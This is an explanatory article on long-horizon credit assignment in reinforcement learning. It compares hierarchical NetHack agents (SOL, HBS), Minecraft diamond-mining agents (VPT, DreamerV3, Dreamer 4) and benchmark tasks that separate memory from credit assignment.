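Henaff and colleagues trained each agent with five seeds. SOL ended with a higher score than the flat agents and was still improving after 30 billion steps. Adding Motif's reward to the score option raised SOL's score further. The controller chose the health option more often when the hero was badly hurt, and in 96% of its decisions at the first experience level. At that level, the hero fought monsters that attacked it but didn't seek out others, so it grew stronger before going deeper.

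A flat agent trained on both the score and the health reward did no better than one trained on the score alone. A hierarchical agent whose options were trained only on the task reward also did no better than the flat agents. Henaff and colleagues conclude that some hard credit assignment problems need both hierarchy and good option rewards.

They also built two small tests with MiniHack. In ZombieHorde, the hero must retreat to a temple and heal between fights. Healing earns no direct reward and restores only about one health point every ten steps. Flat agents stopped improving at about five kills, while SOL went well beyond that. In TreasureDash, the agent has 40 steps to collect gold, worth one point a piece, and leave by a staircase worth 20 points. Leaving at once or collecting gold until time runs out earns 20 points. The best plan, collecting eight pieces and leaving on the last step,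 earns 28. SOL came close to 28, while the other agents scored between 20 and 23.

The discount factor may have contributed to these results. Every agent used $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 100 steps away kept only 37% of its weight. In TreasureDash, this reduces the best plan's advantage over leaving at once from 8 points to about 2 for a flat agent. SOL's controller adds up the rewards within each option without discounting them, so for it the advantage is about 5 points if the discount between options is applied per game step, or nearly 8 if it is applied once per decision. Henaff and colleagues define the discount in game steps, but their printed code appears to apply it once per decision. A milder discount can't be the whole explanation, because the hierarchy without separate option rewards had the same controller and still did poorly.

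### What a set of options can cost

With only two options, a controller may have no good choice in some situations. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, give an exact expression for this cost. They measure regret, the difference between the reward that the best policy would have earned and the reward the agent actually earned while learning. Let $M$ be the original problem and $M_\Omega$ the same problem when the agent can choose only from a fixed set of options. After $n$ decisions that took $T_n$ game steps,

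$$\text{Regret}(M, T_n) = \text{Regret}(M_\Omega, n) + T_n\left(\rho^*(M) - \rho^*(M_\Omega)\right)$$

where $\rho^*$ is the highest average reward per step that any policy can achieve in each problem. The first term on the right is the reward lost while the agent learns to use its options well. This loss can be smaller than for a flat agent because there are fewer decisions to learn. The second term is the reward lost because even the best sequence of options falls short of the best sequence of single actions. It grows with every step and never disappears, however well the controller learns.

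Suppose a flat agent's regret after $T$ steps is $10\sqrt{T}$. A hierarchical agent learns faster, so learning adds only $3\sqrt{T}$ to its regret, but its options lose another 0.02 points per step. After 10,000 steps, the flat agent has lost 1,000 points and the hierarchical one $300 + 200 = 500$. After a million steps, the flat agent has lost 10,000 points and the hierarchical one $3{,}000 + 20{,}000 = 23{,}000$.

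Fruit and Lazaric also show that options can slow learning even when they allow the best possible average reward. In their example, an agent looks for a target on a square grid, and each option moves it in one direction for up to $m$ squares. If an option can stop after any number of squares up to $m$, a well-chosen $m$ reduces regret. But if every option moves exactly $m$ squares, the agent may find it very hard to reach the square next to it, and no value of $m$ meets their condition for an improvement. SOL's adjustable lengths reduce this risk because the controller can choose an option for a single step.

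### Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces: mixing the rewards

Matthews and colleagues used this decomposition as the motivation for Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces (HBS), published in 2026. The result assumes a fixed set of options, while HBS trains its options as it goes, so it suggests why the method might work but does not guarantee it. To reduce the second term, HBS lets the controller mix rewards instead of choosing one at a time. The NetHack agent had five:

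- seeing new map tiles, which is the scout reward and also the task reward
- going up to a shallower dungeon level
- wearing better armour
- eating
- gaining experience

At each decision, the controller gives every reward a weight $\rho_i$ and chooses how long to keep those weights, again up to 128 steps. A single lower-level policy takes the weights as input and learns to maximise the mixture

$$R_\rho = \rho_1 R_1 + \rho_2 R_2 + \dots + \rho_5 R_5$$

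Each weight can be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations, although some describe the same behaviour. Full weight on new tiles and half weight on food would produce an agent that explores but makes detours to eat, whereas SOL would have to switch between one policy for exploring and another for eating.

A reward in HBS therefore doesn't have to produce sensible play on its own. An agent rewarded only for going up would soon run out of levels to climb, but combining that reward with exploration can lead the agent back to a staircase it missed.

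### The 40-billion-step comparison

Matthews and colleagues trained four kinds of agent for 40 billion steps with five seeds each: plain PPO, PPO with some of the extra rewards added to its task reward, SOL, and HBS. All used the fuller interface that ICLR Blogposts proposes and were compared on total scout reward per game. HBS learned more slowly at first, overtook the others at about 5 billion steps and finished highest. Klissarov and colleagues list faster learning as a main benefit of hierarchy in their overview, but here the benefit was a higher final reward.

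The agents also differed in where they went. The Gnomish Mines branch off from levels 2 to 4 of the main dungeon, and the Oracle is further down the main dungeon. A staircase up from the level below the Oracle leads to Sokoban.

| Agent | Gnomish Mines | Oracle | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fewer than half of games | Rarely | Almost never |
| PPO with extra rewards | Much more often than PPO | Rarely | Occasionally |
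| SOL | More often than PPO | Often with some seeds, seldom with others | Occasionally |
| HBS | Much more often than PPO | Often | About twice as often as the next best agent |

Matthews and colleagues plot these rates but give no exact figures. Their charts' scales run to about 80% for the Mines, 30% for the Oracle and 6% for Sokoban, so even the best agent seldom reached Sokoban. Plain PPO probably missed the Mines so often because it always went down and never went back once it had passed the entrance. SOL tended to settle on one branch, which depended on the seed, while HBS was the only agent that often reached both the Mines and the Oracle.

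HBS generally improved as the number of rewards rose from two to five, but SOL got worse. SOL had to treat every new reward as a complete behaviour, and an option that only eats or only looks for better armour is seldom useful for long.

### What happened when the discount factor changed

If hierarchy helps because the controller plans over long periods, lowering its discount factor should remove much of the benefit. To test this, Matthews and colleagues trained PPO and HBS for 8 billion steps with discount factors from about 0.99 to 0.9999. They varied only the controller's discount factor in HBS and kept the lower-level policy's at 0.999.

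PPO improved steadily as its discount factor rose to 0.9995, a horizon of about 2,000 steps. At higher values it collapsed, probably because its estimates of the return became too noisy. Distant rewards therefore matter in NetHack, at least up to that range. HBS's performance hardly changed with the controller's discount factor. It did best with a value near 0.999, the same as the lower-level policy's, and even with a value close to 0.99 it did better than PPO at 0.9995.

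Matthews and colleagues conclude that HBS's advantage probably comes from better exploration rather than long-range reasoning. They describe HBS as a way to tune extra rewards automatically. A researcher who adds four rewards to PPO must choose a fixed weight for each, and with three possible values per weight there are $3^4 = 81$ combinations to try. HBS learns which weights to use and can change them during a game, for example by giving food more weight when the hero is hungry. The improvement with each added reward fits this explanation.

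### How strong is the case for exploration?

The discount experiment is good evidence against the simplest version of the usual claim, that hierarchy helps because the controller is far-sighted. It is weaker evidence that hierarchy did nothing for credit assignment, because the lower-level policy kept a discount factor of 0.999 throughout. That policy learns as if its current weights will last for the rest of the game, so it can take account of rewards about 1,000 steps ahead even when the controller can't. Lowering the policy's discount factor as well would show how much HBS depends on the policy's long horizon.

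The controller's discount factor may also not be directly comparable with PPO's. Matthews and colleagues state that it counts game steps, as PPO's does. However, they built HBS on SOL's code, and the published version of that code appears to apply the discount once per decision. If HBS kept that rule, a controller with $\gamma = 0.99$ and options of 64 steps would have a horizon of about 6,400 game steps, more than three times that of the best PPO agent. HBS's insensitivity to the discount factor would then be weak evidence about short-sighted controllers.

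The experiments also do not measure exploration separately. An agent can get a high scout reward because it tried more varied behaviour during training or because it learned to fight well and eat on time. A comparison with a controller that chose its weights at random would show how much of the gain comes from varied behaviour alone.

The extra rewards also handle some of the credit assignment. Eating helps the hero survive hundreds of turns later, and better armour may matter only several levels further down. HBS can reward both immediately because its designers already knew they were useful. PPO received some of the same help and still did worse, which suggests the hierarchy made better use of it. But the researchers tried the extra rewards with PPO only one at a time and all together, because testing every combination would have been impractical. A better fixed combination might have narrowed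 the gap.

Nobody has yet shown that a hierarchy can find rewards as useful as these by itself in the full game. Henaff and colleagues tried SOL without hand-picked option rewards in the MiniHack tests. One option received the task reward, and the others received learned rewards for visiting different kinds of state. The agent learned more slowly than with hand-picked rewards but ended up about as good. But those tests last at most 1,500 steps and give the agent only a few things to do.

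The results for HBS also come from one game, and mostly from its early levels. The agent dies before reaching Sokoban in more than nine games out of ten, so it rarely faces choices that matter tens of thousands of steps later. If future agents survive long enough to need items they picked up many levels earlier, a far-sighted controller could help more than it did in these experiments.

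## How did agents learn to mine diamonds in Minecraft?

Agents learned to mine diamonds by copying human players, by practising inside a learned simulator of the game, or by both. In 2022, OpenAI's Video PreTraining agent found diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute games after learning from online videos and then from rewards. DreamerV3, which researchers at Google DeepMind first described in 2023, learned without human data but found a diamond in only 0.4% of games. In 2025, Dreamer 4 learned from recorded human play alone and found a diamond in 0.7% of games. None of these agents had to learn from the diamond alone that collecting the first log was useful, because each received rewards or instructions for the items in between.

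### The MineRL competitions

The diamond became the standard goal partly because it is easy to score. A program can check the agent's inventory, the crafting recipes determine the steps, and progress can be measured even when the agent fails. The MineRL competitions, held every year from 2019 to 2021, also gave researchers a shared version of the task, with the same recorded games to learn from and the same limits on training. Microsoft Research counted more than 1,000 registrations for the first competition.

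*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, by Milani, Topin and colleagues, gives the contest's main aim as using human demonstrations to reduce the number of steps an agent must play. According to Microsoft Research's summary, the 2020 rules allowed one machine with a graphics processor, four days of training and 8 million steps in the game. At 20 steps per second, that is about 111 hours of play, or 444 full-length games. Under the contest's design, the organisers would retrain each program from scratch with different textures (the images that cover the blocks) to discourage solutions tailored to one version of the game.

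These limits made it almost impossible to learn from the diamond reward directly. Even an agent that found a diamond in 0.1% of its games would have only a 36% chance of finding at least one in 444 games. Entrants therefore depended on the demonstrations and the milestone rewards, and some divided the task into shorter ones. SEIHAI, the winner in 2020, had a separate agent for each stage and a scheduler that chose between them.

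No entry in the 2019 MineRL competition mined a diamond. By 2021, the organisers worried that their restrictions were discouraging newcomers, so they added a track that allowed any kind of solution. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) reports that entrants in that track obtained a diamond. Outside the contest, Baker and colleagues put the success rate of the best earlier agents, including Align-RUDDER, at about 0.1% in 15 minutes of play. All of these agents used simplified controls.

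The three systems that followed each relaxed the contest's limits in a different way.

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play used | 1,962 hours with recorded keys, 70,000 hours of video | None | 2,541 hours with recorded keys |
| Agent's own play in training | About 194,000 hours | About 1,400 hours | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified, with crafting commands and faster block breaking | Mouse and keyboard |
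| Help along the way | Rewards for 15 kinds of item | Rewards for 12 items | 25 prompts in a fixed order, with a learned reward for each task |
| Discount factor | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Length of a test game | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Games with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The success rates do not rank the methods, since the agents played under such different conditions.

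### Video PreTraining: copying videos, then learning from rewards

People have posted a great deal of Minecraft play online, but the videos, like the recordings of human NetHack games, don't include the players' keypresses. Baker and colleagues' answer, Video PreTraining (VPT), was to train one model to work out the keys and another to play:

1. **Record some play with its keys.** Contractors played for about $20 an hour while a program saved their screens, keypresses and mouse movements.
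2. **Train a model to infer actions.** This inverse dynamics model predicts the action at each frame from the frames before and after it. On recordings kept out of training, it got 90.6% of keypresses right.
3. **Label the videos.** A search found about 270,000 hours of video. After the team removed segments with channel logos, players' faces or the wrong game mode, 70,000 hours remained, and the model added the missing actions.
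4. **Clone the players.** A network with half a billion weights learned to predict the labelled actions from past frames alone. This took nine days on 720 graphics processors.
5. **Specialise in the opening.** The network trained further on about 3,000 hours of video from the first minutes of new games.
6. **Learn from rewards.** A smaller version of the agent then played about 1.3 million ten-minute games.

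The method works because inferring a past action is much easier than predicting the next one. If the inventory appears in the next frame, the player must have just opened it, but earlier frames may not have shown that they were about to. A model that infers past actions therefore needs far less data than one that predicts the next action. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been enough for most of their results.

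Cloning alone taught the agent only the early steps towards obtaining a diamond. The agent chopped trees, made planks, swam, hunted animals and looted villages, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. A separate version, trained by further cloning on 420 hours of contractors building simple houses, also made wooden and stone tools.

The last stage trained the agent with rewards. Each kind of wooden or stone item was worth 1 point in total, divided across the quantity a player needs. Coal and torches were worth 2 points each, and iron ore, iron ingots and the iron pickaxe 4 each. Each diamond earned $8/3$ points and each diamond pickaxe 8, with no limit on either. How far the agent got depended heavily on what it had learned before this stage.

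| Starting point for learning from rewards | How far the agent got |
|---|---|
| No earlier training | Never collected logs reliably |
| Cloning on all the videos | Iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Cloning, then early-game videos | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| The same, without protection against forgetting | Crafting tables |

To keep it from forgetting skills, the agent was penalised for choosing differently from the cloned agent, much like kickstarting in NetHack. The penalty's weight began at 0.2 and shrank slightly after each round of training, to about 0.03 after 4,000 rounds. As in NetHack, the agent was most at risk of forgetting skills it could not practise yet, such as smelting iron, which players did in the videos.

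The penalty also replaced the usual bonus for random actions, which would have pushed the agent towards pressing keys at random when it had no reason to prefer one action over another. In those cases, the penalty pushed it towards acting like a person, for example by holding down the attack key for three seconds when facing a tree.

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games and found a diamond in almost 20%. Human players who were trying to make a diamond pickaxe made an iron one in 57% of games and found a diamond in 15%. But they made the diamond pickaxe in 12% of games, or about four in five of those in which they found a diamond, compared with about one in eight for the agent. Baker and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

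### What was left for VPT to learn

Human players had done most of VPT's exploration. The agent trained from scratch received the same milestone rewards as the others but failed to reach the first milestone, so the rewards alone were not enough. For the agents that had first learned from human play, the milestones shortened the delay between actions and rewards.

Some credit assignment remained, since an action that brings one milestone closer can delay the next. The quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, leaving the crafting table on the surface. But the agent needs a table again for the stone pickaxe, so it does better to take a few seconds to pick the table up first. The trained agent learned to return to tables it had placed earlier, and to burn its old wooden pickaxes as fuel once it moved on to iron. These habits help hundreds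 or perhaps a few thousand steps later, and a discount factor of 0.999 still gives some weight to rewards that far ahead. Players in the videos may have had the same habits, however, so rewards may only have strengthened what the agent had already learned from them.

The agent had no milestones between making an iron pickaxe and finding a diamond. People often take more than 10,000 actions to complete that search, and over that distance discounting reduces the reward to less than 0.005% of its weight. The agent's games lasted only 12,000 actions, so its successful searches must have been considerably shorter. They were also frequent enough to learn from, since even a 1% success rate would have produced 13,000 examples in 1.3 million games.

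### DreamerV3: practising inside a world model

DreamerV3 learns without recordings of human play. It learns a world model, a simulator that predicts what follows from an action, and then trains its policy on sequences the simulator generates, which researchers call imagination training.

The world model does not need to draw every future screen. One part compresses the current image and inventory into a short code. Another part, which has a memory, predicts the next code from the earlier codes and actions, and further parts predict the reward and whether the game will continue. Training repeats the same cycle:

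1. The agent plays in 64 copies of Minecraft at once and stores what happens.
2. The world model learns to predict stored sequences, each 64 steps long.
3. Starting from situations in those sequences, the world model generates about 16 further steps, with the policy choosing the actions.
4. The value function learns to predict the returns of the generated sequences, and the policy shifts towards actions that did better than predicted.

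The policy practises in the simulator, but in the real game it chooses each action directly, without simulating what comes next. DreamerV3 trains on each step of real play about 32 times on average, and it starts its imagined practice from points in the same stored games. A lucky find can therefore contribute to learning many times.

### How sixteen imagined steps can serve a long game

Sixteen steps of Minecraft last less than a second, and almost nothing on the path to a diamond happens that fast. The value function makes such short sequences useful by estimating what would have followed. In the notation used here, the target for each imagined step is

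$$G_t^\lambda = R_{t+1} + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,V(S_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G_{t+1}^\lambda\right]$$

and at the end of the sequence, where the imagined rewards run out, the target is simply $V(S_T)$. The formula mixes estimates of different lengths, as generalised advantage estimation does.

Suppose a 16-step imagined sequence ends just as a diamond comes into view. The sequence contains no reward because the agent hasn't mined the diamond yet, but the value function has learned from other sequences that this view is worth 0.8. Suppose it still gives all the earlier states a value of 0. With $\gamma = 0.997$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the target for the first state is $0.997^{16} \times 0.95^{15} \times 0.8 \approx 0.35$. Once the states in between have correct values too, the target rises to $0.997^{16} \times 0.8 \approx 0.76$. Another sequence that ends at this first state can then extend the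 value estimates back a further 16 steps. About 63 such sequences cover 1,000 steps, even though the agent never imagines more than 16 steps at a time.

The stretches can come from different games. One might begin in a cave where the agent later died and another in a tunnel that led to a diamond, as long as the value function generalises between the similar places where they meet.

The discount factor still limits how much distant rewards can influence DreamerV3. With $\gamma = 0.997$, the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. The reward for a diamond 1,000 steps away is discounted to 5% of its value, and at 3,000 steps (two and a half minutes) to 0.01%. The diamond therefore has practically no influence on what the agent does at the start of a game. The agent collects its first logs because logs, and soon afterwards planks, earn their own rewards.

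### What DreamerV3 achieved, and in which version of the game

Hafner and colleagues gave the agent 1 point the first time in each game that it obtained each of the twelve items on the path to a diamond. They also subtracted 0.01 for every heart of health lost and added 0.01 for every heart regained. A log and a diamond earn the same reward, so a return of about 9 means the agent obtained nine of the items.

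Besides speeding up block breaking and keeping the MineRL contest's crafting commands, they made two smaller changes to the game:

- The program kept the jump key pressed for 200 milliseconds, because one step is too short to trigger a jump.
- The game continued after the agent broke a block of diamond ore. The original task ended at that moment, often before the agent had picked up the diamond and received its reward.

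The agent's observations also helped. Besides a small image, they included exact counts of the items it carried and the largest number of each item it had held so far in that game. These maximums showed which milestones it had already reached, so it did not need to remember them.

Training lasted 100 million steps, more than twelve times the MineRL limit. At 20 steps per second, that is about 1,400 hours of play, or 58 days, so the original paper's figure of about 100 days seems too high. Scientific American (2025) quotes Hafner as saying that DreamerV3 needs around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, which matches the training time with the 64 copies running in parallel.

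*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, reports that DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in all ten training runs. But each run included at least 2,700 games, and by the end of training the agent found a diamond in 0.4% of games. Hafner and colleagues also trained three standard methods on the same task for the same number of steps. DreamerV3 reached an average return of 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow (which learns action values from stored games) and 5.1 for PPO. Some of the agents trained with the standard methods made iron pickaxes, but none found a diamond.

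All four methods had the same milestones and the same easier controls, so this comparison is good evidence that DreamerV3 learned better from its experience. The comparison is weaker evidence that it handled long delays better, because PPO used the same discount factor. DreamerV3's advantage more likely came from learning more from each game. When its developers switched off parts of the learning signal on 14 other tasks, performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct the observations, which gives the agent something to learn from at every step, even without a reward.

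DreamerV3 did its own exploration, which VPT had left to human players, but it had easier controls and milestone rewards to help it.

### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 never plays Minecraft during training. It learns instead from the 2,541 hours of contractors' play that Baker and colleagues had released. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, chose this restriction with robots in mind, since a half-trained robot can damage itself or its surroundings. Like a human player, the agent sees a full-size image, gets no list of its inventory, and has to craft with the mouse.

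These conditions require a much better simulator. DreamerV3's world model had 200 million weights and only had to cover situations that its own agent reached. Dreamer 4's has 2 billion and has to predict the consequences of actions that no contractor took. It generates video one frame at a time by removing noise, as image generators do. In training, the model receives a mixture of a compressed frame $x_1$ and random noise $x_0$,

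$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\, x_1$$

where $\tau = 0$ is pure noise and $\tau = 1$ is the clean frame. It learns to recover the clean frame from the mixture, the earlier frames and the player's actions. To generate a new frame, it starts from noise and cleans it up. Ordinary models of this kind take 64 or more small cleaning steps, which would have allowed less than one frame per second. Dreamer 4 also learns to take large steps that give the same result as two smaller ones, and so needs only four. With other changes to the network, it generates 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than the game itself runs.

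To test Dreamer 4's world model, a person tried to complete 16 short tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and succeeded at 14. In the best earlier Minecraft simulator, they succeeded at 5, because it tended to generate large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's world model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in its simulated inventory sometimes change by themselves.

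Training has three phases:

1. **The world model learns to predict the recordings.**
2. **The agent learns to copy and to recognise success.** The recordings note events such as crafting a stick, and the researchers turned these into 20 tasks. Given a task, the agent learns to predict what the contractors did next and when they completed it. The second prediction serves as the reward.
3. **The agent practises in imagination.** Starting from moments in the recordings, the world model generates new sequences in which the policy chooses the actions, and the policy learns from the predicted rewards. As in DreamerV3, a value function accounts for rewards beyond the end of each sequence. A penalty keeps the policy close to the cloned one, so that it doesn't wander into situations where the simulator is unreliable.

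In the third phase, Dreamer 4 can start from any moment that a contractor reached, including moments deep underground with an iron pickaxe in hand. This removes much of the exploration problem, because an agent that plays the real game has to make the pickaxe before it can practise looking for diamonds.

*Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, an overview of the field with later additions, notes that the larger model generates experience more slowly than earlier world models. However, it is accurate enough to train a policy without mixing in any real play.

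### How much came from the prompts?

During testing, Dreamer 4 received its tasks in order from a fixed list of 25 prompts. The list begins with collecting ten logs and making twenty planks, includes three separate crafting tables, and ends with mining diamonds until the game is over. Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games. The table gives the percentage of games in which four of the agents obtained each item, and the average time Dreamer 4 took when it succeeded.

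| Item | VPT, cloning only | World model and cloning, no prompts | World model and cloning, with prompts | Dreamer 4 | Dreamer 4's time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 0.9 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 91.6 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 2.0 |
| Sticks | 52.6 | 90.1 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 2.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 4.4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 5.0 |
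| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 77.4 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 5.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 6.7 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 22.0 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 9.9 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 28.0 | 51.1 | 58.1 | 11.0 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 1.2 | 27.8 | 39.5 | 12.4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 13.3 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 20.7 |

Without prompts, the cloned agent made an iron pickaxe in one game out of 1,000. With them, it made one in 169 out of 1,000. A cloned agent without prompts has to guess what the contractors were trying to do, and they had many different aims. The prompts also supply the plan. Dreamer 4 doesn't have to work out how much wood it will need, because whoever wrote the list had already decided on ten logs.

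The world model mattered too. An agent trained to imitate the same recordings with the same prompts, but without first learning to predict video, made an iron pickaxe in only 0.6% of games. An agent that started from Gemma 3, which Google had trained on far more images and text, reached 11.2%.

Practice in imagination then raised the rate from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. It made little difference to the early items, which the cloned agent already obtained almost every time. Only Dreamer 4, the agent with this practice, found diamonds, in seven games. If the two agents had been equally likely to find diamonds, all seven successes would have gone to Dreamer 4 in only about one in 128 such tests. The improvement is therefore probably real, but with so few successes, the true diamond rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%.

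A successful game took about 20.7 minutes on average, or nearly 25,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent had to avoid fatal mistakes throughout, but it did not have to assign credit over the whole game. Each prompt had its own reward, so learning to collect the first log did not depend on the reward for the diamond.

The last prompt is the longest and the least successful. Only about one in forty games with an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond, although more than 45 minutes remained on average. VPT found one in about a quarter of such games, which were much shorter. VPT was trained in the real game and received a reward each time it found a diamond, while Dreamer 4 could learn only from diamonds found by contractors or in imagined play. Dreamer 4's discount factor is also lower. A diamond 5,000 steps away keeps 0.00003% of its weight, which gives the agent hardly any reason to prefer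 one tunnel over another. Its learning rule uses only whether an action did better or worse than expected, not by how much, so even this small difference could in principle be enough, but errors in the value function are likely to swamp it.

Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but that figure counts all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues found for VPT. Baker and colleagues trained VPT on only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the fair ratio is about 28.

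### Taking the milestones away

*ARM-FM (2025)* compares learning with and without intermediate rewards in Craftium, an open-source game that resembles Minecraft. Every game takes place in a new world, and the task's only reward is for mining a diamond, which requires collecting wood, stone and iron first. A PPO agent trained on this reward alone made negligible progress. A second PPO agent also received rewards from a "reward machine", an ordered set of sub-goals written by a large pretrained model, and consistently learned the whole sequence.

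Both agents used the same learning method, so the difference in their results came from the sub-goals. The sub-goals may have helped by giving the agent something to find early on or by shortening the delay before each reward, but the comparison doesn't separate these two effects. It does show that a person doesn't have to write the sub-goals. Align-RUDDER had extracted them from demonstrations, and here a model supplied them from general knowledge.

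Work in 2026 has continued to separate choosing the next step from carrying it out. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents (2026)* trains a world-model agent with 200 million weights to follow instructions in the MineRL diamond task. The agent learns from rewards and from recorded play, which the researchers divided into segments and labelled with instructions. It is held to the contest's original limit of 18,000 frames and scored by the sum of its milestone rewards.

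In April 2025, Jeff Clune, one of VPT's developers, told Scientific American that killing the Ender Dragon, the game's most fearsome monster, was an even bigger target than mining diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft (2026)* reports that language-model agents beat the game the following year.

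## Can credit assignment be tested apart from exploration and memory?

Researchers can largely separate credit assignment from exploration and memory in small, purpose-built tasks, but not in full games of NetHack or Minecraft. A NetHack agent that never gets past Medusa may have failed at any of the three, and researchers cannot tell which from its score. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL? Decoupling Memory from Credit Assignment* (2023) tested memory and credit assignment separately and found that a Transformer let agents remember for much longer but did not help them assign credit over long delays.

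### One small task for each failure

A room with 1,000 levers that are always in the same places would test exploration alone. One lever gives a reward as soon as the agent pulls it, and the others do nothing. The agent has nothing to remember and can easily tell which action earned the reward, but it needs about 1,000 random pulls on average to find the right lever.

A corridor can test memory. At the start, the agent sees a sign that shows which way to turn at the far end. Nothing further along repeats the direction, and the agent gets a reward immediately after a correct turn. Since a random turn is right half the time, the reward is easy to find. An agent that still guesses after long training has probably not remembered the sign.

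The usual test of credit assignment is Key-to-Door, a task from *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018). *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) describes a version with 120 steps. The agent has 15 steps to pick up a key, which earns no reward, and then 90 steps to collect apples for small rewards. In the last 15 steps it can open a door for 10 points, but only if it has the key. The agent can always see whether it has the key, so it doesn't need to remember picking it up. The rooms are small, so exploration is not the main obstacle either. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), agents learned a similar task from recordings of random moves.

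The apples make it harder to see what the key is worth, because each one gives a random reward. Suppose an apple gives 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and the agent collects 20 apples per game. Its total from apples then has a standard deviation of about 13 points, more than the 10 points it gains from having the key.

### Measuring memory length and credit length

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) defines one length for memory and another for credit assignment, so researchers can check how much of each a task demands before testing agents on it.

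A task's memory length is the number of recent steps that an agent needs in order to predict what comes next as well as it could from the whole game so far. Let $h_{1:t}$ be the full history of observations and actions up to step $t$, and $h_{t-n+1:t}$ its last $n$ steps. The memory length is the smallest $n$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid h_{t-n+1:t}, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid h_{1:t}, a_t]$$

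always holds and the same is true of the probabilities of the next observation. Ni and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy never has to look further back than this. It may need far less. In Key-to-Door, an agent can simply head for the door at the end of every game, whether or not it remembers the key.

Credit length measures how long it takes before the best action starts to pay off. Let $G_n(h,a)$ be the average total of the next $n$ rewards if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows its policy. If $a^*$ is the best action in the long run, the credit length at that moment is

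$$c(h) = \min\{\,n : G_n(h,a^*) > G_n(h,a') \text{ for every worse action } a'\,\}$$

The credit length of a whole task is the longest credit length that an optimal policy encounters. If several policies are optimal, the definition uses the one with the shortest credit length. In the 120-step version of Key-to-Door, picking up the key does not affect the rewards until the door phase, so the credit length is more than 90 steps.

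Under this definition, a milestone reward for obtaining a log in Minecraft reduces the credit length of attacking a tree to about 60 steps, the time needed to cut the log with a human player's controls. But the credit length of the whole task stays long if even one early choice, such as how many logs to collect, matters only much later.

Ni and colleagues applied the definitions to existing tests and found that many mixed the two abilities or required less of them than the tests' length suggested. The table gives some of their estimates.

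| Task | Longest game, in steps | Memory an optimal player needs | Credit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Original T-Maze (2001) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Key-to-Door, long version | 530 | Short | 530 |
| MiniGrid-Memory, 17 by 17 | 1,445 | At most 51 | At most 51 |
| Memory Maze, 15 by 15 | 4,000 | Long | At most 225 |

A game of MiniGrid-Memory can last 1,445 steps, but a good player needs no more than 51, so it is a weak test of long memory. Nobody has a practical way to calculate these lengths for a game like NetHack, and the computation for memory length can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

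### What happened when the sign moved back one step

Ni and colleagues designed the two T-Mazes in the table, which are almost identical. In the passive version, the agent starts at the sign, walks down a corridor and turns left or right at the junction. It has exactly enough steps to get there and receives a small penalty for every step it is behind schedule. A wrong move in the corridor is therefore penalised immediately, which is why the credit length is 1. A perfect player scores 1 point per game, and one that walks straight down the corridor and guesses averages 0.5.

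In the active version, the sign is one step behind the starting point, so the agent has to step back to read it, which brings no immediate reward. If it walks straight ahead instead, the only disadvantage comes at the junction, where it has to guess. Moving the sign by one step raises the credit length from 1 to the length of the whole game.

Ni and colleagues gave agents either an LSTM or a Transformer as memory, let both see the entire game so far, and trained each with ten seeds. In the passive maze, the LSTM agents began to fail when games reached 250 steps, while the Transformer agents solved every length up to 1,500, the longest tested. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. Results in Key-to-Door were similar. Transformers did help with delays of around 100 steps, and using more than one layer greatly improved their results at those delays. But agents with four layers did no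 better than agents with two, and neither solved the long versions.

Comparing the mazes rules out the simplest alternative explanations. Transformer agents that could remember a sign for 1,500 steps should have been able to do so for 250. They also reached the junction in the active maze, since their average return was above zero. But they failed to learn that stepping back at the start was worthwhile.

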